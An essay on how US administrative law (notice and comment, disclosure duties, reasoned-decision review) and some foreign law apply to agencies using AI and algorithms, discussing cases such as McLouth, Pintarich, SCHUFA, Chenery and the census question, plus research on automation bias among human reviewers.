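- Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, goes further. As the Yale Journal on Regulation summarises her view, analysis and reasoning must also stay with people, not just the final choice. She calls the "human in the loop" "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". She does see good uses for AI in government, but drafting the justification for a rule is not one of them.
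- Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect the Act to constrain agencies very little. If a published rule deals with the evidence, the alternatives and the significant comments, a court is unlikely to ask how AI contributed unless something outside the rule suggests overreliance. They point out that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments.

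Jones and Ünel are probably right about most lawsuits, for the reason Frankfurter gave in 1941. But a presentation that budgets 12 minutes per proposal is the kind of outside evidence that could make a judge suspicious. Ascher and Lewis explain well what officials owe the public, but that duty may be hard to enforce when nothing leaks. Dooling has to explain why an agency head may sign a justification that junior staff wrote, which has been normal for decades. The best answer is that people in the agency did the thinking, and the agency head can call them in and ask for their reasons.

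Jones and Ünel also suggest that an agency is on firmer ground if a model proposes three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, than if it proposes one that the agency simply adopts. Having three options at least gives the official something to decide, but it doesn't help much if the model left out the best one.

### A letter that nobody read

An Australian court has gone further than the American ones and asked whether a computer's output counts as a decision if no official has examined it. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, typed some details into a computer system, which produced and sent a standard letter that he had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, if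 Pintarich paid by the end of January. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed nearly all of the interest.

Pintarich lost in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). Two of the three judges agreed with him that the letter naturally read as settling the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

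Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have looked instead at whether the official had authority, whether the agency was following its normal practice, and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the tax office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference between that situation and this one.

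Kerr had the better argument, at least for a future in which agencies use a lot of AI. In this case, the majority's test let the tax office benefit from its own official's inattention, even though the test seems to take human thought seriously. An agency could in principle keep the unread outputs that suit it and disown the rest. The majority replied that the facts were unusual and that an agency would normally need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. That reply was more reassuring in 2018, when the software was filling in templates, than it is now.

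The majority's rule could also help some people. If a machine rejects a disability claim and no official considers it, the claimant could argue that the agency has not decided the claim and must still do so. But that leaves her waiting, possibly with no decision to appeal. A legislature can override the rule. Kerr noted that Australia's business names statute already treats a computer's decisions as the agency's own.

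European law looks instead at how much the output affects what happens next. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but refused to disclose how it had weighted the factors behind it, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

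The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low enough score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could be left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

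Under this approach, the formal power to say no does not exempt an arrangement from the rules on automated decisions if people hardly ever use it. The ruling still allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. Treating a score as a decision when an agency relies heavily on it is more honest than nominal approval, because the agency then has to protect people accordingly.

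The ruling leaves unclear how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but the ruling does not settle whether following it 80% of the time is. A bank may also have an innocent reason for nearly always following a score, since the score may nearly always be right.

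### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

An official with the power to say no might consider the file conscientiously and still approve a bad output. Ben Green centres his criticism on this problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies make things worse, because a government can use the human reviewer to justify a faulty system and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

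Most of the evidence since then supports him. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. They were not civil servants, but the European Union's rules for high-risk AI rely on this kind of human oversight.

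Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, can be very large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong.

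Two studies of public services are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment came shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants unusually wary. The comparison also can't rule out that people trust both kinds of advice too much.

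The other study used a real mistake. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This was probably because they also had the caller's account of what had happened, which the score did not use. The radiologists had only the image that the software had supposedly analysed. If that explanation is right, an agency can improve review by giving officials their own source of information, such as a phone call with the claimant.

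Better AI makes human review harder to justify on grounds of accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Adding a person tended to lower performance where the AI was better than the people, while the combination tended to gain where the people were better. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's. A reviewer of a very accurate system will see few errors and may stop expecting any, and a language model's errors tend to come with fluent reasons. An agency can still have good grounds for requiring a person's approval, such as making somebody answerable for the result, but it shouldn't assume that the approval also makes the result more accurate.

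### What override rates can show

The override rate, the share of outputs that officials reject or change, is the easiest evidence of real review to collect. Some rates are very low. Poland used to sort unemployed people automatically into three groups, which determined the help they could get. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. In Spain, the Eticas Foundation found that police kept the automatic risk score for victims of domestic violence in about 95% of cases.

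A rate near zero across thousands of difficult cases is a good reason to investigate. It resembles the humanities grants case, where nobody could name a grant that DOGE had kept because its staff disagreed with ChatGPT. But an override rate cannot show by itself whether review is working. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 500 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
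|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Overrides only when the file gives a reason | 300 | 250 | 50 | 300 |

The random reviewer has the highest override rate and nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. An agency that set its staff a 5% override target might get a similar result, because people under time pressure would find cases to reject. A target would also make it easy to get around a test like the one in *SCHUFA*, since a bank could tell its staff to approve a few low-scoring customers each month.

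An agency would do better to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It could put some cases with known mistakes into the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which ones, and count how many they find. Airports test screeners similarly, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. The agency could also have officials decide a random sample of cases before they see the system's output, which would show how often the output changes their minds and whether their decisions improve. Both methods take staff time, and the agency must make sure that no planted mistake reaches a real claimant.

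### When there are too few people to review

Many agencies lack staff time. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, provided that they had minimal privileges and the department monitored them continuously. He was talking about IT and security tools, not benefit claims. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

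The Department of Transportation, like the USDA, is short of staff. ProPublica reports that the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. They are among the people who would have had to check what Gemini writes.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It proposes that agencies use no more AI output than their staff can review, and that they avoid using a model where checking its answer would take as much work as producing one themselves. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision much more easily than a claim that it is consistent with every relevant decision.

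That is a sensible rule for regulations, because a mistake in one can affect the whole country and an agency can usually write fewer of them. It is harder to apply to benefit claims, because an agency can't choose to receive fewer, and waiting a year for a careful human decision also harms the claimant. For these claims, it may be reasonable to let a well-tested system approve the clear cases by itself and assign the available staff to proposed refusals. Rojas's conditions would not be enough for the refusals. When a security tool wrongly blocks a laptop, continuous monitoring may catch the mistake within minutes and an engineer can undo it. But monitoring may show nothing unusual when a benefits system wrongly refuses a pension, because a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one until somebody reads the file.

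## When a model must go through notice and comment

An official who reviews a model's output looks at one case at a time, after the agency has chosen the model and started using it. Notice and comment lets the public object before a standard applies to anyone, and an agency must offer it when making a legislative rule. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that a computer model was such a rule, although the agency had called it a tool.

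### What section 553 requires

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out the steps of notice and comment (a proposal, public comments, answers and a final rule). Under the U.S. Code (2011), the opening notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceeding, the legal authority for the rule, and either the terms or substance of the proposed rule or "a description of the subjects ...". People may then send written data, views or arguments. Agencies typically allow 30 days for comments and don't have to hold a hearing.

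Before it issues the final rule, the agency has to answer only the significant comments. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) explains that a comment is significant if accepting it would change the proposal, or if it casts doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. Pure speculation does not count. A court can set the rule aside if the agency ignored a significant comment.

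Guidance is exempt from notice and comment. It includes interpretive rules, in which an agency says what it thinks existing law means, and general statements of policy, in which it says how it expects to use its discretion. Section 553 also exempts rules on internal procedures, rules on benefits, grants and contracts, and cases where the agency has good cause to skip comment. Congress has overridden the benefits exemption for some programmes, including Social Security.

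A legislative rule settles a question that a policy statement would leave open. If a rule limits a benefit to people with savings of $2,000 or less, an applicant with $2,100 can't argue that the limit is too low. If the limit appears only in a policy statement, she can, and the official must be willing to listen.

### A groundwater formula that became a rule

McLouth Steel's plant in Trenton, Michigan, produced a sludge that the EPA listed as hazardous waste. A company could ask the agency to exempt its own waste, and McLouth did so in 1981. The EPA evaluated the request with a computer model called VHS, for "vertical and horizontal spread". Staff entered the amount of waste and the concentration of each contaminant in the liquid draining from it. The model then estimated how far groundwater would dilute the contaminants before they reached a well, and the EPA compared the result with health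 standards. The model assumed something close to the worst case and left out conditions at the actual disposal site because they could change. It predicted lead and cadmium levels above the standards, and the EPA refused the exemption in November 1986.

McLouth argued that the EPA had made a legislative rule without proper notice and comment. The EPA replied that the model was a non-binding policy and "one of many tools". In *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Lee M. Thomas* (Williams, 1988), the appeals court in Washington gave little weight to that description and looked at how the agency had used the model. When another steel company criticised the model's treatment of large volumes of waste, the EPA had answered that the model was final and that it would not consider such comments.

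The EPA pointed out that it had departed from the model's predictions in four of about 100 final decisions. In three of them, it did so because the data entered into the model were faulty, and an agency can correct the facts to which it applies a rule without reconsidering the rule. In the fourth, the EPA granted an exemption on condition that the company ran the model on every batch of waste. None of the four decisions showed that the EPA was willing to question the model itself.

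The same reasoning would apply to many AI systems. A benefits office might let caseworkers correct a mistyped income but forbid them to question how much weight the model gives to income. Even if caseworkers overrode the model in well over 4% of cases, it would still be a rule on how much income counts. The office would also gain little by arguing that the model decides only part of the case. The VHS model covered six of the eleven factors the EPA had to consider, and the court held that a conclusive answer to one part of a decision can be a rule.

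The EPA also argued that it had invited comments on the model in a notice about six other companies' waste. The notice's summary did not mention the model, which appeared further down under the heading "Approach Used to Evaluate Delisting Petitions", with the details in an appendix. The court said that an agency may not introduce a rule in "this crabwise fashion". McLouth did not have to prove that better notice would have changed the result.

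The court left the EPA free to either put the model through proper notice and comment or keep it as a policy and stay open to every challenge in every case. The second option is realistic for a hundred or so waste petitions, but much less so for 200,000 benefit claims, where an agency uses a model because it can't argue about each one.

*McLouth* is harder to apply to a language model. The VHS formula always gave the same answer to the same inputs, so the public could have commented on it. A language model may treat two similar claims differently, and an agency could say that there is no fixed standard to publish. But claimants are bound by what the agency does with the output. If caseworkers must deny every claim that the model marks as doubtful, the instruction to follow the mark is a standard that people could comment on, even if the marks are erratic.

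### What the agency has to disclose

People can say little of use about a model if they can't find out how it works. American courts dealt with this problem in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about dust from new cement plants. The EPA had set a limit of 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, relying partly on a test at one plant that measured about 0.20. It released the details of the test only in April 1972, four months after adopting the limit. An engineer working for a cement company then recalculated the result and got about 0.40. If that figure was right, the plant had exceeded the limit that the test was supposed to show was achievable.

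The judges said they were not competent to decide whether the engineer was right. They sent the matter back because the EPA had not answered him, and they held that an agency may not base a rule on data that is, to a critical degree, known only to the agency. Judges who can't check the science can still make sure the agency gives the data in time to someone who can, and answers them.

The same court applied the duty to a computer model in 2007. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had raised truck drivers' daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. The court had earlier doubted the agency's cost-benefit analysis, which treated 10 hours of driving as no more tiring than 10 hours of rest. So the agency prepared a new analysis using a model of crash risk, but it disclosed the method only with the final rule. *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier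 Safety Administration* (Garland, 2007) held that this broke the law because the public could not comment on the method and the agency had left critical parts of it unexplained.

The ruling didn't find 11 hours unsafe. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the appeals court in Washington, later described the agency's failures as "technical shortcomings", and the agency adopted the 11-hour limit again. Disclosure gives critics a fair chance to find mistakes, but the agency may still adopt the same rule.

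In *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the FCC had written rules for internet service over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. It released its staff's studies only after issuing the rules, and with parts blacked out. The court ordered it to disclose the rest. According to ARRL, the radio operators' association that brought the case, the court said no precedent lets an agency "cherry-pick" by relying on some parts of a study and withholding the others. By the same logic, an agency that cites a model's 95% overall accuracy should not be able to withhold the finding that the model is only 80% accurate for applicants with rare diseases.

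### Will the duty survive?

Section 553 invites the public to submit data, but it doesn't expressly require an agency to disclose its own studies, data or methods. Courts derived that duty from the right to comment, reasoning that people can't usefully comment on evidence they haven't seen. Brett Kavanaugh, one of the three judges in the radio case, wrote that *Portland Cement* was inconsistent with the Act's text and with *Vermont Yankee*, which bars judges from adding procedures of their own. He followed *Portland Cement* only because it bound him as an appeals court judge, and he is now on the Supreme Court, which doesn't have to follow it.

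Adam Crews, a law professor at Rutgers, builds a warning on this (Crews, in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*). Today's judges tend to ask, "But where does the statute say that?" Every attempt to stretch the duty to cover AI therefore gives the Supreme Court an opportunity to abolish it. He thinks the risk depends on what the AI did:

- If it sorted public comments or suggested replies, the duty probably does not apply, since the comments are already public.
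- If it produced the equivalent of a staff report, such as a forecast, the agency plausibly has to disclose what the report says.
- If challengers demand the prompts as well, they are asking for an extension of the doctrine.

Crews would have courts wait for agencies to develop customs of disclosure and then hold them to those customs. Courts have done this with the length of comment periods. The Act sets no minimum, but ACUS long recommended at least 30 days, agencies mostly complied, and courts now treat 30 days as the usual minimum.

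His account of the legal risk is convincing, but the remedy is weaker. The Yale Journal on Regulation's summary of the debate asks what happens in the meantime, and what to do if bad habits take hold. Agencies would set the standard for their own openness, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has already declined to explain how it used AI in a rule. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a disclosure duty to section 553, which would also give textualist judges the statutory text they are looking for.

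### Agencies that do not know what they bought

An agency can't disclose what its supplier hasn't told it. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, published in Notice & Comment, traces much of this difficulty to purchasing rules. The government buys most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a fast procedure for commercial goods. Congress wanted the government to buy things the way a business does, so agencies must use the procedure wherever they can, and sellers need not give them more rights than other customers get. Those customers do not normally get a model's training data, its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its audit logs. The White House has told agencies to ask for better terms, but its memos don't bind a supplier until an agency gets those terms into the contract.

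Goodwin and Salem want the slower Part 15 used when AI will support decisions, because it lets agencies negotiate terms on training and auditing. They argue that otherwise an agency generally can't both buy a commercial model and comply with the APA. That probably goes too far. None of the three disclosure cases required anything comparable to a model's training data, and most commenters could do little with billions of weights. They would learn more from the instructions the agency wrote, the score at which it denies a claim, and the error rates it measured on its own past cases. An agency can publish all of these unless its contract forbids it. It could also let people run invented cases through the system during the comment period, so a disability lawyer could test whether changing one phrase in a doctor's letter changes the result.

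Testing from outside has limits. Commenters can learn that a model penalises a phrase without learning why, and they can miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases. Their findings also apply only to the version they tested, which the supplier may replace the following month.

### When the text stays the same and the model changes

In Arkansas, nurses used to judge how many hours of care a disabled person needed at home. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. Some people lost many hours of help even though their health had not improved. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* describes an amputee whose care the algorithm reduced because they had no "foot problems".

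Several recipients sued, and in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour because they were likely to show that the state had not given the public adequate notice of the new method. The court was applying Arkansas law, and a federal agency making the same change might have avoided section 553's notice-and-comment requirements through the exemption for benefits, unless another statute required comment.

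Replacing nurses with an algorithm is at least an obvious change. Replacing one version of a model with another is easier to miss, and Caputo proposes a test for deciding when it should require new process. An agency would have to act when an update makes a material difference to any of four things:

- Outcomes, such as the share of claims the system denies.
- Reasoning. If the old version relied on work history and the new one relies on medical evidence, claimants need to send in different documents.
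- Particular groups, for instance where accuracy rises overall but falls for one of them.
- The system's basic architecture.

The agency would then update the system's file, called the Model and System Dossier, give public notice, and explain the effects it expects.

Suppose a benefits agency decides 200,000 claims a year and its model denies 30% of them, or 60,000. After an update, the model denies 36%, or 72,000. Each year 12,000 more people go without a benefit, although the wording of the regulation hasn't changed. Chance can't explain the rise, because random variation across that many claims would normally move the rate by only a fraction of a percentage point.

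The 12,000 is also a net figure. If the new version denies 21,000 people whom the old one would have approved and approves 9,000 whom the old one would have denied, the update changes the result for 30,000 people. A second update could change as many results without moving the denial rate from 36%. The agency can find out how many results would change by running both versions on the same past claims before it switches.

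Any fixed threshold would be easy to get around. If an agency must give notice whenever the rate moves by two points, six updates of one point each would add the same 12,000 denials without requiring notice. Comparing each version with the last one open to public comment, rather than with the previous version, would close this gap.

A higher denial rate may also be an improvement. The old version may have overlooked records showing that some claimants had gone back to work, in which case the new one applies the regulation more accurately. To find out, experienced officials would have to decide a random sample of the 21,000 claims themselves. The agency should publish the result with its notice, because otherwise commenters will mostly be arguing about a percentage that could reflect either better or worse decisions.

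The legal objection comes from *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Department of Labor had changed its view on whether mortgage loan officers were entitled to overtime pay and had not asked for comments. The appeals court in Washington had held that an agency that significantly revises a settled interpretation has "in effect amended its rule" and so must go through notice and comment. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules, including revised ones.

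Caputo answers that his test looks at substance. When an update materially alters the standard that people face, he writes, the agency "has amended its rule in fact", so the Act's ordinary process for amendments should apply. That sounds uncomfortably like the doctrine the Supreme Court rejected in *Perez*. *McLouth* provides a better answer. *Perez* applies only to interpretations that lack the force of law, and a model that caseworkers must follow is more than an interpretation. Section 553 covers amending a rule as well as making one, so a material change to a binding model already requires comment. But this answer doesn't help claimants when officials remain truly free to reject the model's output, or when the programme is exempt. In those cases, Caputo's test would need a statute to support it.

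He is also unclear about how much process he wants. He first asks for something "less onerous than full notice-and-comment rulemaking", and then says that the amendment process should apply, which for a legislative rule means full notice and comment. The difference matters because suppliers can release several versions of a model in a year, while the soot standard took three years to change. An agency that had to complete the full process for every material update might keep running a version with known errors. The good-cause exemption could cover an urgent repair, but it could hardly cover routine quarterly updates.

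Congress could create a shorter procedure for updates, in which the agency publishes a comparison of the old and new versions and accepts comments for 30 days. It could keep the full process for changes to the system's goals or to how the agency weighs a wrongful denial against a wrongful payment, because the public has the most to contribute on those choices.

### Comments written and read by AI

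In 2017 the FCC received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers. Corcoran reports that 94% were duplicates and that one college student used software to submit over seven million. That left about 1.3 million unique comments, any of which might have been significant. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments.

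Whether that is a good idea depends on what comments are for. Corcoran identifies four purposes. Comments make rules more accurate, give courts a record to check, give the rule some democratic legitimacy, and honour a citizen's "right to be taken seriously". He expects AI to help with the first two, because staff could read more of the useful material and a judge could review the agency's answer to each group of similar comments. He worries more about the other two, because the software he describes mostly sorted comments into positive and negative, which treats arguments as votes.

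Current language models can do much better than that and pick out the argument in each comment. The greater danger now is that a summary ranks arguments by how many people made them. In the cement case, one engineer's calculation mattered more than any number of letters for or against the standard would have. An agency could test for this by hiding a few strong, unusual objections among real comments and checking whether they reach the person who decides.

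Tara Aida's *Ticking the Boxes* argues that sorting comments well is not enough, because section 553 presumes that people do the work. Answering a critic in writing can make an official notice a weakness in the proposal. Aida imagines a housing agency that has AI draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies. The public might find the agency unusually responsive, although nobody there had read even the best comment in full. An agency could also tell the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". Aida thinks a model given that order would be less likely than a junior official to develop doubts halfway through.

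Critics can object that officials are often committed to a proposal long before the comments arrive, and she acknowledges this. She argues from how people think and write, not from a comparison of rules made with and without AI, so the size of the loss is unknown. An agency could also give the model the opposite instruction and ask for the ten comments most damaging to its proposal, which a tired team might miss among a million. Aida suggests that agencies disclose the models and perhaps the prompts they used, which would let outsiders see which instruction they gave. She also accepts that if AI comes to determine the substance of rules, technical tests and outside review of the system may improve those rules more than written exchanges do.

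AI can also help the public comment. A truck driver may know from experience what the eleventh hour at the wheel is like but not know how to criticise a crash-risk model. With AI's help, she could find the assumption that contradicts her experience and explain why correcting it would change the result, which is roughly what makes a comment significant. Companies already pay lawyers and consultants to do this, so Caputo thinks ordinary people may gain more from AI than companies do.

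The same tools let an opponent of a rule generate thousands of different and plausible technical objections, each of which the agency might have to answer. Caputo suggests checking that a real person is behind each comment. That would discourage mass campaigns, but who wrote a technical argument hardly matters, since a calculation is right or wrong whoever submits it. Authorship matters much more when a comment reports an experience. If software invents 5,000 drivers who say they feel alert after 11 hours, an agency that believes them will write a more dangerous rule.

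## Reasons and judicial review of expertise

After an agency issues a rule, the losing side often sues. The judges usually know less about cement dust or crash risk than the agency does, so they review its reasons and rarely ask whether it got the answer right. This works reasonably well if the reasons have some connection with how the agency decided. That is harder to assume now that a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision in under a minute.

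### The agency's own reasons

An agency has to defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), which concerned managers of a utility company who bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission found that they had paid a fair price and hidden nothing, but it would not let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

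The courts had not done this. The Commission's lawyers then gave the justices a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the Commission had enough experience of reorganisations to justify a strict rule. The justices refused to uphold the order on that basis because Congress had given this policy judgment to the Commission, and the Commission had not made it. A court that supplied the missing reason would be making the judgment itself.

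The managers' victory did not last. The Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the U.S. Supreme Court wrote when it upheld the second order in 1947. So the *Chenery* rule makes the people with the legal power to decide commit to a reason, even though it may not change the outcome.

Suppose a benefits agency refuses a disability claim and the file contains only a model's score of 31 out of 100. If the claimant sues, the agency can't defend the refusal by having a newer model write a convincing explanation for the judge. It would have to take the claim back and decide it again.

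The reasons must also be rational. In 1977 the federal road safety agency adopted a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. It dropped the rule in 1981 because carmakers planned to fit about 99% of cars with belts that drivers could easily detach. In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained itself. If detachable belts were no use, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency had not discussed. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) quotes the test from that case, which requires an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

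A decision also fails if the agency relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important part of the problem. An article in The Regulatory Review explains why this is hard to check with AI. Amazon once built a hiring model that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", because most of the résumés it had learned from came from men. An agency could rely on such a model without knowing that sex had affected the results.

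The Administrative Procedure Act forbids "arbitrary" and "capricious" action, but its text does not state the demanding duty in *State Farm*. Pierce presents the duty's future as a choice between a textual and a pragmatic approach. Textualist judges may therefore threaten this duty in the same way as the duty to disclose data.

### The census question

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were citizens. His stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Experts at the Census Bureau advised against the question. They predicted it would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1% and preferred to work out citizenship from government records.

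In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably reject the Census Bureau's advice to rely on administrative records alone for citizenship data. Under that approach, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census also asked about citizenship, and it had not yet built the model to make those estimates. The majority said the decision called for "value-laden decisionmaking" and that Congress had given that choice to the Secretary.

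But a different majority found that his reason was contrived. The government's own documents showed that Ross began working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Staff sought a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before Ross himself approached the Attorney General, and the Justice Department then made the request. The Court sent the decision back. An agency may have unstated political reasons, but the reason it gives must have played some part in the decision.

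Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He feared that opponents of any policy could now allege a hidden motive and drag the courts into "an endless morass of discovery and policy disputes".

Language models are very good at finding the best rationale for a decision. An official who has already decided can ask a model for ten justifications and pick the one most likely to survive in court, without seeking one from another department. The prompt would be strong evidence of pretext if challengers saw it. The challengers in the census case saw more than 12,000 pages of internal material because the government agreed that it belonged in the record. Pretext would be much harder to prove against an agency that deleted its chat logs.

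### How judges review a model

Agencies relied on computer models long before language models, and judges found ways to review them without following every equation. In 1979 the EPA limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted every new plant to remove 90% of the sulphur, but the EPA let plants burning low-sulphur coal remove as little as 70%. The EPA's model predicted about 20.6 million tons of national emissions in 1995 under either standard, because a costly uniform standard would encourage companies to keep old, dirty plants running. The flexible standard would also cost $500 million less a year.

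The Sierra Club replied that the model assumed too low a price for oil and too much growth in nuclear power. The EPA changed both assumptions and ran the model again. This time the uniform standard produced lower emissions than the flexible one, but only by 100,000 tons, at an extra cost of $1.8 billion. That is $18,000 for each additional ton avoided, compared with an average of $1,161 a ton under the flexible standard in the original run.

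In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld the flexible standard and listed several safeguards for the use of such models. The agency should publish its assumptions and data, consider comments on them, and admit the uncertainties. Responsibility for the policy must stay with "the agency rather than the computer". The EPA's staff knew which assumptions drove the result, could change them when a critic objected, and could then explain why they still preferred their standard. An agency that simply accepts a language model's recommendation can do very little of this.

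A model also has to resemble the thing it represents. Making aluminium leaves behind large blocks of carbon that contain cyanide and arsenic. The EPA required companies to treat this waste before burying it, and it used a standard laboratory test to predict how much poison would seep out. The treated waste passed the test, but the liquid that seeped out of it in the landfill contained 6.55 milligrams of arsenic per litre in September 1996, above the test's limit of 5. The test imitated a municipal landfill, but the company handling the waste had buried it in its own landfill. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the D.C. Circuit found the EPA's use of the test arbitrary and set the treatment standard aside.

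Four years earlier, the judges had rejected an air-pollution model for a similar reason. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, the model assumed the pollutant was a gas leaving a 10-metre chimney at 20 degrees Celsius, but the chemical, which manufacturers use to make foam, is not normally a gas at that temperature.

A benefits model could fail in the same way if it scored 97% on tidy test files but then had to process handwritten doctors' notes. Good test results should not be enough for a court to uphold its use if the agency's own monitoring showed that it was getting real claims wrong.

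Courts demand less justification from an agency when nobody can yet check its prediction. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Commission had admitted that it might be wrong and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science.

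*Baltimore Gas* is a poor precedent for defending an AI forecast that an agency's staff do not understand. In 1983 nobody could know how a waste store would behave over thousands of years, but an agency can usually find out a good deal about how its model behaves by testing it.

### Law for the judges, science for the agency

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, particularly where it depends on facts the agency knows well. Older decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain in force. Where Congress expressly gives an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate", judges set the outer limits and check the agency's reasoning within them. The decision did not change the lenient standard judges use to review agencies' factual findings and policy choices.

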